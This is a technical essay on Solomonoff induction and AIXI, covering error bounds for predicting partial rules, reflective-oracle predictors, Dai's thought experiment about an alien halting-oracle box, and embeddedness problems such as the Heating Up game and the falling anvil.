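Let the error at an answer be the probability that normalised $M$ gives to the wrong bit. For a computable sequence, the sum of all errors is finite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the sum can be infinite for copied bits. It can be infinite even if every answer is 0 and only the questions vary. The divergence is slow, and the sum is guaranteed to reach only about $\log N/\log\log N$ at infinitely many positions $N$.

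However, the sum is always finite if each error is first raised to a fixed power greater than one. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shows how both can be true. Its sum grows without limit, but its squares add up to less than 1.65. An error above 10% adds more than 0.01 to the sum of squares, so $M$ can make only finitely many errors of this size.

The proof that the plain sum can diverge uses a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Bob distributes a total probability of at most 1 over binary strings, and each string must have at least as much as its two continuations together. Alice places weights on strings, also at most 1 in total. Both can increase these amounts but never reduce them. Bob's error at a string is Alice's weight on it divided by his probability for it, and Alice wins if the errors along some path add up to more than 1.

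Bob could win if he knew all of Alice's weights in advance, but Alice can wait for his reply. She starts by putting a weight of 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. To keep the errors on this path from exceeding 1, Bob must give 0 a probability of at least 1/2.

- If he gives it more than 1/2, he has less than 1/2 left for the string 1. Alice places her remaining 1/2 there and wins.
- If he gives it exactly 1/2, he has to pass all of this on to 00, so the string 01 can never get more than 1/2. Alice places her remaining 1/2 on 01, and the errors on that path come to at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4.

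$M$ is in Bob's position because its approximations from below can only grow. Alice's weights represent the probability of wrong answers, and because a program can play her strategy, $M$ must assign a fixed share of its own probability to them. Alice nests these games on longer and longer strings to make the sum of the errors exceed any limit.

An infinite sum has a strange consequence for long-range forecasts. Let an even bit of 0 mean that the sun has risen, and let the odd bits come from a black box with no known connection to the sun. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that, for some outputs of the box, the probability of a sunrise tomorrow approaches one, but the product of all the later daily probabilities is zero. If the error on day $n$ were $1/n$, for example, the probabilities for days 1,000 to 1,000,000 would multiply to about 0.1%. Somebody who forecast in this way would never worry about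 the next morning but might come to expect that the sun will fail to rise some day. (This product uses the box's output as it arrives. A forecast made today has to average over what the box might show, so the result doesn't imply that AIXI would bet against the sun.)

### Bounds for classifiers

The bound for general rules is very weak. For a rule with a $k$-bit program, the sum of squared errors is at most on the order of $k^4 2^{2k}$, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential growth is necessary.

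They obtain a much better bound for *classifiers*, rules whose answer depends only on the current question, if the classifiers run within a computable time limit fixed in advance. Primality is such a rule. The proof idea comes from an older method for learning from experts. There are fewer than $2^k$ classifiers with programs shorter than $k$ bits. If we always follow the majority of those that have made no mistake so far, each mistake we make eliminates at least half of them, so we make at most $k$ mistakes. The time limit lets us list the classifiers without getting stuck on programs that never answer.

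The bound improves again if the predictor doesn't have to predict the questions. In *causal conditioning*, each program receives the questions as input and outputs only the answers. A program for the correct rule keeps its full weight of $2^{-k}$ whatever the questions are, so the argument for computable sequences still applies. The plain sum of the errors is at most $k\ln 2$ plus a constant, even without normalisation.

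| Setting | Bounded sum | Size of the bound | For $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any computable rule, questions predicted too | squared errors | $k^4\,2^{2k}$, times a constant | about $10^{68}$, times the constant |
| Classifier with a time limit, questions predicted too | squared errors | $k^3\log^4 k$, times a constant | about $2\times10^{9}$, times the constant |
| Any classifier, questions given as input | plain errors | $k\ln 2$, plus a constant | about 69, plus the constant |

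AIXI's mixture conditions causally on its own actions. If the agent types a number and the environment replies whether that number is prime, the bound in the last row applies to the replies, whichever numbers the agent types. If a teacher chooses the numbers, they arrive as observations, and AIXI loses this bound.

One could redesign the agent to also take the teacher's questions as input. But the designer would have to know in advance which part of each observation is a question, and the agent would have no probabilities for future questions to use in its plans. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also point out that causal conditioning doesn't work if one wants consistent probabilities for several overlapping sets of answers.

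### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world it models. An agent that is part of the physical world might instead use $M$ to predict its actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this agent *joint AIXI*. Each action then counts as evidence and raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it.

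In joint AIXI's model, the agent's actions take the place of the unpredictable questions. Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment in which each percept copies the action before it. AIXI's ordinary mixture always gives this environment's percepts at least a fixed positive probability. But by the 2011 theorem, joint AIXI's probability for the same percepts falls to zero for some action sequence. With normalisation, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic computable environment that doesn't end, whatever the actions are.

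Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that, for some action sequences, the errors of the normalised version still add up to infinity. Its probability for the whole sequence of copies therefore also falls to zero, even though each single prediction becomes nearly certain.

Wyeth and Hutter assume worst-case actions because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to prove anything about the agent's behavior. They acknowledge that the agent may never produce a harmful sequence of actions.

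### A predictor that is one of its own hypotheses

$M$ has trouble with partial rules because its mixture lacks the hypothesis "follow the rule where it applies, and elsewhere predict whatever $M$ predicts". The hypothesis is missing because it would have to use $M$'s predictions, which no program can approximate from below.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a predictor whose hypotheses are all programs that can consult a reflective oracle. This is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that use the same device, and some of its answers are random. With the oracle, a program can calculate the predictor's own forecasts to any accuracy.

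The combined hypothesis makes the same forecasts for the questions as the predictor, so any advantage it has must come from the answers. The predictor therefore can't make up for bad answers with good guesses about the questions. By dominance, the hypothesis's total advantage is at most about $K\ln 2$ plus a constant, where $K$ is the length of the rule's description. For a deterministic rule, the plain sum of the predictor's errors on the answers therefore stays below this bound, which is again about 69 plus a constant for a 100-bit rule. The predictor doesn't need to be told which bits are questions.

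Kusum's results also cover rules that involve chance. If a teacher picks numbers in any way and gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of them, then with probability one the predictor's probability for the correct verdict approaches 90%. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether normalised $M$ can learn rules of this kind. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely, and Kusum notes that the new result doesn't settle the question for ordinary $M$.

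A rule may also give only a range, such as a probability between 60% and 70% that the next bit is 1. The predictor's forecasts then approach that range, and the expected sum of their squared deviations from it is finite. Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence. If the predictor keeps giving 1 a probability of about 70%, about 70% of the bits it forecasts this way are 1.

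### Garrabrant's two questions

While working on logical uncertainty, Scott Garrabrant asked about two sources that no program can describe completely. The first, in the post *two questions about solomonoff induction*, is a coin that lands heads with a fixed, uncomputable probability $r$. Garrabrant asked whether $M$'s probability for heads converges to $r$. In the second, a fair coin produces the odd bits, and an adversary who has seen all earlier bits chooses the even bits in an uncomputable way. Here the question is whether $M$'s probability for the odd bits converges to one half.

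For the uncomputable coin, a commenter suggested comparing $M$ with Laplace's rule of succession, which after $h$ heads in $n$ flips predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. After 7 heads in 10 flips, for example, it gives 8/12, or 67%. This rule is computable and converges to $r$. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) gives a formula for such cases, in which the rule's expected extra loss, compared with someone who knew $r$, grows like $\tfrac12\ln n$. The total is therefore not finite, contrary to what the commenter thought, though after a million flips of a roughly fair coin it is only about 7 in natural-log units. The expected sum of $M$'s squared errors is at most the rule's expected extra loss plus a constant, so the average squared error goes to zero. But because this bound keeps growing, it doesn't rule out occasional large errors continuing forever.

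A different argument answers the question for almost every $r$. Laplace's rule gives exactly the right forecasts for a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The flips of such a coin follow a computable law, so with probability one $M$'s forecasts converge to Laplace's, which converge to the bias. So $M$ converges to $r$ for every $r$ except possibly a set of total length zero. Nearly all numbers between 0 and 1 are uncomputable, so this result covers nearly all the coins Garrabrant asked about.

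The case with the adversary seems harder. Lattimore and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply because a fair coin isn't a deterministic rule. But "the odd bits are heads with probability one half" is a computable rule that involves chance, so by Kusum's theorem the answer is yes for the predictor with a reflective oracle. None of these papers settles the question for ordinary $M$.

Kusum's theorem on ranges also implies that the reflective predictor's forecasts for the uncomputable coin converge to $r$, without exceptions. If $r$ lies between 0.70 and 0.71, the forecasts approach that range, and they also approach every narrower range with rational endpoints that contains $r$.

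### Could a physical source produce a bad sequence?

Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that the sequences that make an eventual failure of the sunrise certain have probability zero under every computable law. By Solomonoff's theorem, the sequences on which unnormalised $M$ fails to converge also have probability zero under every such law. If the bold version of the physical Church–Turing thesis holds, any real questioner follows a computable law, so the whole stream does too, and $M$'s errors on the answers have a finite sum with probability one.

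A computer programmed to produce a bad sequence on purpose could build the string $z$ by appending a bit whenever an estimate exceeded $2^{-n}$. But it could never determine whether $z$ was complete, so it would have no way to decide when to start on the next piece.

A related result suggests what kind of source would be needed. *The sum 2^{KM(x)-K(x)} over all prefixes …* (Andreev and Kumok, 2014) proves that the ratios $2^{-K(x)}/M(x)$ can add up to infinity along the list of yes-or-no answers for a recursively enumerable set. The halting list is also a list of answers for a recursively enumerable set, and no known physical process could display it.

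However, the zero probability is for infinite bad sequences. A real questioner can produce any finite beginning of one by chance. The standard theorem can also allow many errors before $M$ converges, because its bound depends on the complexity of the whole stream, including the questions. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but a realistic probability law for films would be extremely complex. If it took a billion bits to describe, the standard bound on the sum of squared errors would be about 350 million. The bound for classifiers depends only on the rule and its time limit, so it stays the same however complicated the films are. I think this is the main practical value of these theorems, since bad sequences are unlikely to occur.

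The thesis could still be false. Sterkenburg cites a remark by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature, as far as he knows, isn't subject to the limits of computability that apply to statisticians. Even if no program could generate the questions, normalised $M$ would still eventually learn a computable rule for the answers, because the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues holds regardless of where the questions come from.

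## Could a human recognise a device that no program can imitate?

If the physical Church–Turing thesis is false, there might be a device whose answers no program could reproduce. A person who tested it might come to believe that it was genuine, while a reasoner whose hypotheses are all programs seems bound to reject that conclusion whatever the tests show. Human reasoning would then have an advantage that didn't depend on speed.

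### The aliens' box

In 1958, the logician Martin Davis asked how we could ever rule out that extraterrestrial visitors will present us with a device that computes a non-computable function. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) quotes his question. Davis thought there were fairly convincing reasons to believe this would never happen.

In *Crystal Ball Theory* (2004), the logician Harvey Friedman imagines that somebody finds a sealed crystal ball with a keyboard in the Nevada desert. The user types in a Turing machine of at most 100 instructions, and within moments the screen displays HALTS or DOES NOT HALT. The makers guarantee the first 1,000 answers, and any attempt to open the ball destroys its contents.

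The computer engineer Wei Dai used a similar story to challenge universal induction. In Dai (2005), *is induction unformalizable?*, an advanced alien civilisation tells people on Earth that some physical laws are not computable. The aliens provide a free sample of a black box that answers one halting question an hour and offer to sell more at a reasonable price, but nobody may look inside. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, so many people are ready to buy. However, the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It reasons with the universal prior, which gives zero probability to the existence of halting oracles, so it concludes that the sample has answered every question correctly by chance.

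The argument behind the story has five steps:

1. A Solomonoff reasoner gives positive probability only to hypotheses that are programs.
2. No program answers every halting question correctly, so the hypothesis that the box does so has probability zero.
3. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any factor is still zero.
4. A sensible person gives the hypothesis a small positive probability at the start, and enough correct answers will convince her.
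5. Universal induction therefore doesn't fully capture sensible induction.

Suppose the person starts with a probability of one in a billion that the box is genuine, and expects a fake to guess by coin flip. Each correct answer doubles the odds that the box is genuine. After 30 correct answers, a little more than a day of testing, the odds are about even, and after 50 they are about a million to one.

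### Is the person right to be convinced?

Hal Finney, another participant in the discussion, rejected the fourth step. He argued that a real halting oracle would have to contain an actual infinity, and that our disbelief in such things rests more on mathematics than on observation. Anyone who accepts the universal prior should conclude that the aliens are cheating. Finney's further claim that halting oracles are theoretically impossible is too strong. As Ord and Kieu explain in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, the diagonal argument yields a contradiction only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function. An oracle that answers questions about ordinary programs is not an ordinary program, so whether such an oracle could exist is a question for physics.

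Moshe Looks suggested that the box might solve the halting problem only for programs up to some enormous size $S$, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel passed this hypothesis on to the list. Some program can do this, so the AI would give the hypothesis a positive probability. Looks said it would be his best guess. Goertzel added that a finite mind can't tell "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have".

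Dai replied that the AI's probability for this hypothesis would be only about $2^{-S}$. Answering all questions about programs of up to $S$ bits is equivalent to knowing roughly the first $S$ digits of Chaitin's constant, which no shorter program can produce. As $S$ grows, the AI's probability goes to zero, while a person's levels off at some positive value. Even if the box had passed every test on programs of up to $S$ bits, the AI would assign a probability of only $2^{-100}$ to the box being right about all programs of up to $S+100$ bits.

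This is a real difference between the two reasoners, but no test could reveal it in full. Asking about every program shorter than 20 bits would take about 120 years at one question an hour, and there are roughly $2^{100}$ times as many programs of up to 120 bits.

### Would a richer prior help?

If the reasoner's hypotheses could consult a halting oracle, the reasoner could believe in the aliens' box, but it would give zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for programs with such an oracle. The same problem would recur at every higher level of oracle.

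Dai had earlier proposed skipping all these levels by measuring complexity in the language of set theory. In that scheme, every description of an object adds $n^{-l}$ to the object's probability, where $l$ is the length of the description and $n$ is the number of symbols in the alphabet. A description need not include a way to compute the object. Halting oracles have short descriptions of this kind, so they get a positive probability.

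A theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski shows that this prior has a gap too. No sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not true. Suppose the aliens sell a device that correctly classifies every sentence of set theory as true or false. A description of the device in set theory would define truth for set theory, so no such description exists, and the new prior gives the device probability zero. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai later generalised the argument to priors based on other logics.

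A commenter there objected that asking the device about its own answers could produce a contradiction, in which case zero would be the right probability. Dai answered that the device only has to classify the sentences of one particular language. Describing the universe that contains the device would require a richer language, so no contradiction follows.

Another commenter asked whether, under the richer prior, the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1" adds to the probability of 0 or of 1. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms neither prove nor refute it. Dai answered that the description adds to the probability of whichever is correct. The drawback is that we may then have no method for finding the prior's probabilities, not even one that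 converges to them in the limit.

Dai's other argument applies to any probability distribution $P$ over the whole numbers. It adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number not definable in fewer than twelve words". Given a very small threshold that is easy to write down, let $x$ be the smallest number whose probability under $P$ is below it. For example, if $P(x) = 2^{-x}$ and the threshold is one in a million, then $x$ is 20. The description of $x$ stays short even if the threshold is extremely small. A prior that favours everything with a short description should therefore give $x$ a fair probability, but $P$ does not, because $x$ was defined to have a probability below the threshold.

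One reply was that Solomonoff's prior wouldn't count the phrase as a description, since nobody can use it to compute $x$. Dai asked in response how we can be sure that no uncomputable physics would let somebody build a device that finds $x$ and shows it to us. Another critic, Abram Demski, questioned whether probability should depend on description length alone. *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) gives a version of the argument that avoids this assumption. For a series of thresholds that shrink extremely fast, it builds a rival distribution $P'$ that gives much more probability than $P$ to the number each threshold picks out. The ratio $P/P'$ at these numbers falls towards zero, so $P$ doesn't dominate $P'$.

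The argument shows that no definable prior dominates every definable prior, but not that people escape the same limit. If one could write down how a given person would distribute her confidence over all possible claims, one could use Berry's construction to find a blind spot in her distribution too. Dai himself asked whether the fault lay in the formalism or in our intuition about induction, and these arguments alone don't settle which.

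### Hypotheses as methods of prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave what I think is the best reply to the original story in the 2009 discussion. We can read each program in Solomonoff's mixture as a method of prediction rather than a theory of what the universe is, and $M$ is guaranteed to do about as well as any computable method. If a person's reasoning is computable, some program in the mixture makes the same predictions she does, including those she makes because she believes in the aliens' box. Her total lead over $M$ in log loss then stays below a constant, even if the data come from an uncomputable source.

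A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes such a method. Scientists run the programs they have asked the box about, and a forecaster predicts at each step whether the program will stop now. If the box has displayed "never halts", she gives stopping a probability of zero. If it has displayed "halts", she gives stopping a small probability at every step. She combines this with another method in case the box is a fraud. The procedure is computable even if the box isn't.

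$M$ wouldn't need the box for these forecasts, because its mixture contains programs that simulate the laboratory's computer. A better test uses something that $M$ can't compute. Suppose two boxes both emit the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, and the second box shows each digit just after the first box does. $M$ can hardly predict the first box better than by guessing. But a short program can treat the first box as a coin and predict that the second will repeat it. If this program is 100 bits longer than one that treats both boxes as coins, the two programs have equal weight after 100 matching digits, and after 120 the odds are about a million to one in favour of the copying program.

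This is the problem of copied bits again, so normalised $M$'s probability for a match approaches one. A person convinced that both boxes show Chaitin's constant also expects them to match, but her belief lets her predict nothing else beyond the few digits she can work out. $M$ thus learns to predict one uncomputable source from another, though no program in its mixture generates either.

### A short trial

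The reply's practical value depends on the size of the constant. A forecaster who treats the 1,000 guaranteed answers of Friedman's crystal ball as coin flips loses 1,000 bits. If it takes more than 1,000 bits to describe how a particular mathematician forecasts, the comparison with her doesn't guarantee that $M$ will do better than coin flips in this trial.

But $M$ doesn't have to imitate the whole mathematician. If a simple rule, such as copying one box's digits to predict the other's, does nearly as well as she does, only the length of that rule matters. A commenter observes that about a thousand bits of data are enough to offset a thousand bits of improbability. I expect most of what a person learns from testing a box to be a simple rule like this. The constant could still matter if her success depended on years of mathematical training, though in a fair comparison $M$ would have received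 the same textbooks as input.

### Does M share the belief?

Suppose somebody asks the aliens' box whether each program halts, going through the programs in a fixed order. The claim that all its answers will be correct is then a prediction of the infinite halting list. $M$ gives that list probability zero, as does Dai's AI.

Over finite stretches, $M$ behaves differently from the AI in the story. Its loss on the first $n$ correct answers grows roughly like $\log_2 n$. If the loss were exactly $\log_2 n$ bits, $M$ would assign probability $n/(n+m)$ to the next $m$ answers all being correct. After a million correct answers, that is 99.9% for the next thousand and 50% for the next million. Such predictions are not those of a forecaster that attributes the box's success to pure chance.

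A convinced person would assign a probability of nearly 100% to all future answers being correct. But she can't use this confidence to predict what the screen will display, because she doesn't know which programs halt. She can only predict that the display will agree with any later check, and $M$ can predict that as well as she can.

I don't think $M$ shares her belief. The belief is about infinitely many programs, including those that nobody will ever check, and $M$ cannot assign it a positive probability. A simulated believer inside the mixture doesn't change this, since $M$ uses only the believer's forecasts. Dai has found a real gap if induction is supposed to tell us what exists, but if it is only supposed to predict observations, the gap makes $M$ worse than any computable person by at most a constant.

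### From predictions to rewards

An agent that predicts only slightly worse can still lose a lot of reward. In Dai's example, $M$ plays against a being with a hypercomputer, a device that can compute more than any Turing machine. In every round, $M$ guesses the digit to which it assigns the higher probability, and the being then shows the other digit. $M$ is wrong every time, while the rule "always guess 0" is right whenever $M$ has guessed 1.

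Yudkowsky replied that one should count log loss instead of wrong guesses. $M$ loses at least one bit in every round, but by dominance its total loss exceeds that of a fair coin by at most a constant. The probability it assigns to the actual outcome must therefore approach one half, and is eventually only very slightly below it.

This defends $M$ as a predictor, but it doesn't help an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess and always follows $M$. Such an agent earns nothing, whereas "always guess 0" earns about half of the available reward. We can see this from the frequencies. If 60% of the digits were 0, a forecaster who always gave 0 a probability of 60% would lose about 0.97 bits per digit, compared with at least 1 for $M$. The difference would grow without limit, which dominance rules out. The share of 0s must therefore approach one half. (An agent that tossed a coin would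 also earn about half, as long as its opponent couldn't foresee the toss.)

Yudkowsky asked for an example without a superior adversary. Dai answered with one that uses the *busy beaver numbers*. $BB(n)$ is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with $n$ states takes before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function. A screen shows $BB(1)$ ones and then a zero, then $BB(2)$ ones and a zero, then does the same for $BB(4)$, $BB(8)$ and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 pays $2^{-100}$ whatever appears, while a bet on 0 pays 1 if a zero appears and nothing otherwise.

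A person who understands the sequence can prove that, after the first few runs, always betting on 1 is better than any other computable strategy. She can't calculate when the next zero will appear, but the proof doesn't require it. More generally, Dai argues that people can sometimes prove one choice better than another without being able to compute the value of either.

Dai expects an agent that uses $M$ to do worse. When a run of ones reaches a length with a simple description, such as twice the length of the previous run, the agent may assign a probability above $2^{-100}$ to a zero coming next. It then bets on 0 and loses the small certain payment. Dai argues that this will happen infinitely often, so that the total loss has no limit.

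This example is less convincing than the one with the adversary. Dai doesn't prove that $M$ keeps assigning these simple lengths so much probability, and $M$ might learn from earlier runs that zeros don't appear there. The bad bets would also be extremely rare among the enormous numbers of ones, a problem Dai anticipated by suggesting a sequence that grows more slowly. Still, the adversary example alone shows that Yudkowsky's bound doesn't extend to reward in an uncomputable world. AIXI's optimality result doesn't cover such a world either, since it averages only over environments that programs can describe.

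### Could finite tests identify an oracle?

So far we have assumed that the tests convince the person. Finney asked how strong her evidence could be. Suppose the aliens had only found a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which would mean that P = NP. Their box could then solve problems that defeat human experts, and its solutions would pass every check. Finney found such an algorithm much easier to accept than a true oracle.

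Dai suggested generating hard problems together with their solutions, for instance a map of towns drawn so that the shortest route is known in advance. Finney worried that problems made this way might be easier than typical ones. In any case, a box that solved them would demonstrate great computing power, which a program can also have.

Interactive tests can go further. Leitsch and colleagues describe one for checking whether two networks are the same except for their labels. If the box answers that they are different, the tester secretly picks one in each round, shuffles its labels and asks which it was. If the networks are actually the same, the box can do no better than chance, so it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. Such tests exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. These problems are all computable, so they don't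 include the halting problem.

For halting questions, the answer "never halts" is the hard one to check. Running the program can refute it but not confirm it, so the tester needs a proof. As in the proof game, no program can calculate in general how long that proof might have to be. Leitsch and colleagues conclude that a finite set of questions with known answers can expose a false oracle but can't prove that an oracle is real. They suggest it would be striking if the box answered equally fast however long the known proofs were, because no known proof system behaves that way.

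A more general obstacle arises if the scientists accept the answer "never halts" only when they can prove it from some fixed set of axioms. A program could then alternate between running the machine in question and searching for a proof that it never halts. If the axioms are sound, this program gives the correct answer to every question the scientists could check, even if they went on testing forever, so they could tell it from the device only by its speed.

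The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues therefore implies that normalised $M$ learns to predict the box's answers in any trial made up of checkable questions. In Dai's story, it would eventually predict, as the scientists do, that the sample will pass its next test.

A device's speed can be evidence of unfamiliar physics, but not of a full oracle. *On Hypercomputation* (Taranovsky 2004) discusses Friedman's notion of "weak hypercomputers", which solve the halting problem only for programs below a certain length. They are compatible with the physical Church–Turing thesis, because a program that contains the right finite information can reproduce their answers. The crystal ball is one of them. A program that stored the answers in a table would be fast, but a table for all programs of up to 410 bits would need more than the $10^{122}$ bits in the estimate that Aaronson cites. A ball that quickly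 answered hard questions about much longer programs would therefore suggest unfamiliar physics. Confirming that it was a full oracle would require knowing that it also worked for programs with more bits than the universe has atoms.

The aliens could also explain how their device works. Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, imagines giving the ball a machine that halts only if the Goldbach conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Davis doubts that anyone would accept the display DOES NOT HALT as a proof, but thinks it would be different if the aliens explained the ball. Taranovsky likewise expects better evidence from a physical theory that made many confirmed predictions and also gave the right answers to mathematical questions. Such a theory could make it reasonable to believe in an oracle, though it too would rest on finitely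 many experiments. As Davis (2006) points out in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, any finite output is the beginning of both computable and uncomputable sequences.

### If human reasoning is not computable

Yudkowsky's reply assumes that people are computable. The usual reason for thinking so is that people are physical and physics is computable, but in Dai's story physics is not computable. Anyone who uses the reply therefore needs a separate argument that brains don't use the same uncomputable physics as the box.

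In a later message, Friedman tells another story, in which people might recognise such a device. Officials test the crystal ball on a family of very hard mathematical questions. They choose about 100 of the questions at random and offer prizes for solving them, and mathematicians take about a century on average to solve each one. The ball's answers match every solution. Friedman adds that no circuit small enough to fit into the Milky Way can answer randomly chosen questions from this family. He remarks that the story now seems to prove that human intelligence goes well beyond any deterministic computational model.

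The conclusion depends on assuming both that the mathematicians succeed and that no such circuit could succeed. If physics is computable, the mathematicians, with their books and computers, are a computing system that fits into the galaxy. The two assumptions then conflict, unless the mathematicians' success depends on chance. Friedman's story shows what evidence against the computability of human reasoning might look like, but nobody has such evidence.

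Dai considered a person who adds a hypercomputer to her own mind and starts "thinking uncomputable thoughts". If she kept a private halting oracle, she could predict Chaitin's constant without losing any bits, while $M$ would lose $n$ bits on the first $n$ digits, give or take a constant, so $M$ would have no guarantee against her. But if the oracle's answers also appeared on a screen before each prediction, $M$ could learn any computable method she could apply to them. Her lasting advantage would come from access to the device, even if she were no better at mathematics than anyone else.

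### Could anyone set up the test?

Suppose somebody mixes genuine oracles with imitations and pays for telling them apart. The organiser can mark the boxes in secret, so deciding when to pay requires no uncomputable step. But the test needs at least one genuine oracle, and nobody can build one if the physical Church–Turing thesis holds. A ball with a limit on program length is compatible with the thesis, but some program reproduces all of its answers, and AIXI's mixture contains that program. Dai's test is therefore conceivable but, on present evidence, not physically realisable.

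## Tasks that depend on the agent's own computation

Dai's test needs a device that probably cannot exist, but a box with a thermometer is enough for another kind of task, where the reward depends on how the solver arrives at an answer.

The argument that AIXI's mixture covers every physically realisable task assumes that the agent affects its reward only through its actions. The argument doesn't apply when the reward also depends on the agent's temperature, its power consumption or the text of its program, because AIXI's hypotheses receive only its actions as input.

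### A box with a thermometer

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the Heating Up game. A box contains ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent can take all ten by cracking the box open, but this requires reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute forwards and extremely laborious to compute backwards. The box has a thermometer and destroys its contents if it detects too much heat coming from the agent. An agent gets a reward of 1 for taking a single prize, 10 for cracking the box without overheating, and nothing if it overheats.

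Two agents could both reach for a single prize, one after thinking briefly and the other after trying a trillion inputs to the hash. Their actions are identical, but only the first agent is rewarded. Soares concludes that no pairing of agent and environment in Hutter's framework can represent this game.

A person would do reasonably well at this task. If the thermometer is set to allow for body heat, she can take one prize at no risk, and she couldn't reverse the hash in her head anyway.

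AIXI's result depends on where its computation happens. In the formula, it happens outside the world and gives off no heat. If someone could connect a robot to such a computer, AIXI would learn how the box works, reverse the hash and take all ten prizes. A physical machine running the formula would take none because, as Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), it would compute forever and never act.

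In every cycle, AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before it acts, whichever action it chooses, so it can't keep itself cool by choosing differently. If this much computing sets off the thermometer, AIXItl gets nothing in every round and will learn to predict that. The rule "the box always destroys its prizes" fits everything AIXItl observes, and none of its actions would produce evidence against it.

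The thermometer responds to heat, a side effect of all physical computing, and a cooler machine could pass. The test therefore doesn't single out AIXItl, though anyone could design one that made a particular agent fail.

The game also raises a harder question about what an agent "could have done". AIXI compares actions by feeding each one into its hypotheses. For a deterministic machine in a deterministic world, physics already fixes the action, and Soares asks what it would mean for the machine, as part of that world, to output something else. Whether a machine could have cracked the box without overheating depends on its hardware as well as its choice.

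### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

An agent with a model of itself might foresee that it will overheat. AIXI cannot have an exact model of itself, because its hypotheses are programs and no program computes its choices. The mixture therefore contains no world with a working AIXI inside it, and the guarantees based on dominance do not cover such a world.

AIXItl is a program, but it is too slow to be one of its own hypotheses. Suppose it considers all programs of up to 10 bits and gives each of them 1,000 steps per cycle. There are about 2,000 such programs, so AIXItl and any world that runs it need about two million steps per cycle, while each hypothesis is limited to 1,000. Raising the limit doesn't help, since AIXItl's running time rises with it. Soares remarks that a predictor of this kind would assign zero probability to its own existence.

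AIXI can often choose good actions without a model of itself. It needs only a program that computes its percepts from its actions, just as a chess program can work out what its moves do to the board without modelling itself. A small program can also roughly describe something much larger than itself. Lacking a self-model can reduce AIXI's reward if AIXI affects the world other than through its actions, for example by giving off heat, or if the world can alter AIXI other than through its percepts.

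### The anvil

A falling anvil is the usual example of the world altering the agent. In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger worries that a robot controlled by AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer. AIXI's formula assumes that AIXI will choose all its later actions in the same way as now, so none of its hypotheses can represent an anvil damaging the part that chooses them.

What AIXI would expect instead depends on its experience. If grit on the lens has often spoiled its view, it might predict that smashing the camera will let it see more clearly. Or it might expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body is gone.

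The mixture contains a substitute for death: programs that give zero reward forever after the anvil falls, whatever the agent does. An anonymous specialist on AIXI, answering an earlier version of Bensinger's criticism, saw no real distinction between the end of all observations and an endless series of blank ones with the worst possible reward. The specialist added that AIXI can also represent many kinds of damage, since a world in which the command for the left arm starts to move the right arm is another computable environment.

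Bensinger replies that a program that matches the agent's whole history and then falls silent needs extra instructions for the change, so a shorter program that carries on gets more probability. For the same reason, he doesn't think it would help much to add a special symbol for death or to allow programs that halt.

A few bits of program length can determine whether AIXI removes its own computer. Suppose AIXI controls a robot that earns a reward of 0.50 per step, and only two programs fit its history. The shorter program predicts that removing the heavy box in the robot's chest will help it move and raise its reward to 0.51 per step. The longer program also models the box as containing the computer that chooses the robot's actions, so it predicts that the reward will drop to zero. If the longer program is 10 bits longer, its odds are 1 to 1,024. AIXI then expects about 0.5095 per step without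 the box, so it removes the box. If the program is only 5 bits longer, its odds are 1 to 32, the expected reward is about 0.495, and AIXI leaves the box alone.

Neither Bensinger nor the specialist proves which program would be shorter in a realistic case, and the answer probably depends on the part of the robot. A program that simulates physics and reports the signal on the camera's cable needs no special rule to predict that the signal will stop when the anvil crushes the cable, because the anvil crushes the simulated cable too. But the same program has to feed AIXI's actions into the simulated arm from outside, so it needs an extra rule to stop them when the simulated computer breaks. AIXI may therefore learn more easily that it needs its camera and motors than that it needs its processor.

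The specialist also questioned whether humans do any better, since people don't fully understand their own workings either, and any learner may fail to realise that an anvil is dangerous before trying one. Bensinger grants that his knowledge of his own brain is limited. But he can see what drugs and injuries do to other people, and he applies this to himself because he takes himself to be like them. AIXI can learn just as much about other brains, but it has no hypothesis in which a brain of that kind makes AIXI's choices.

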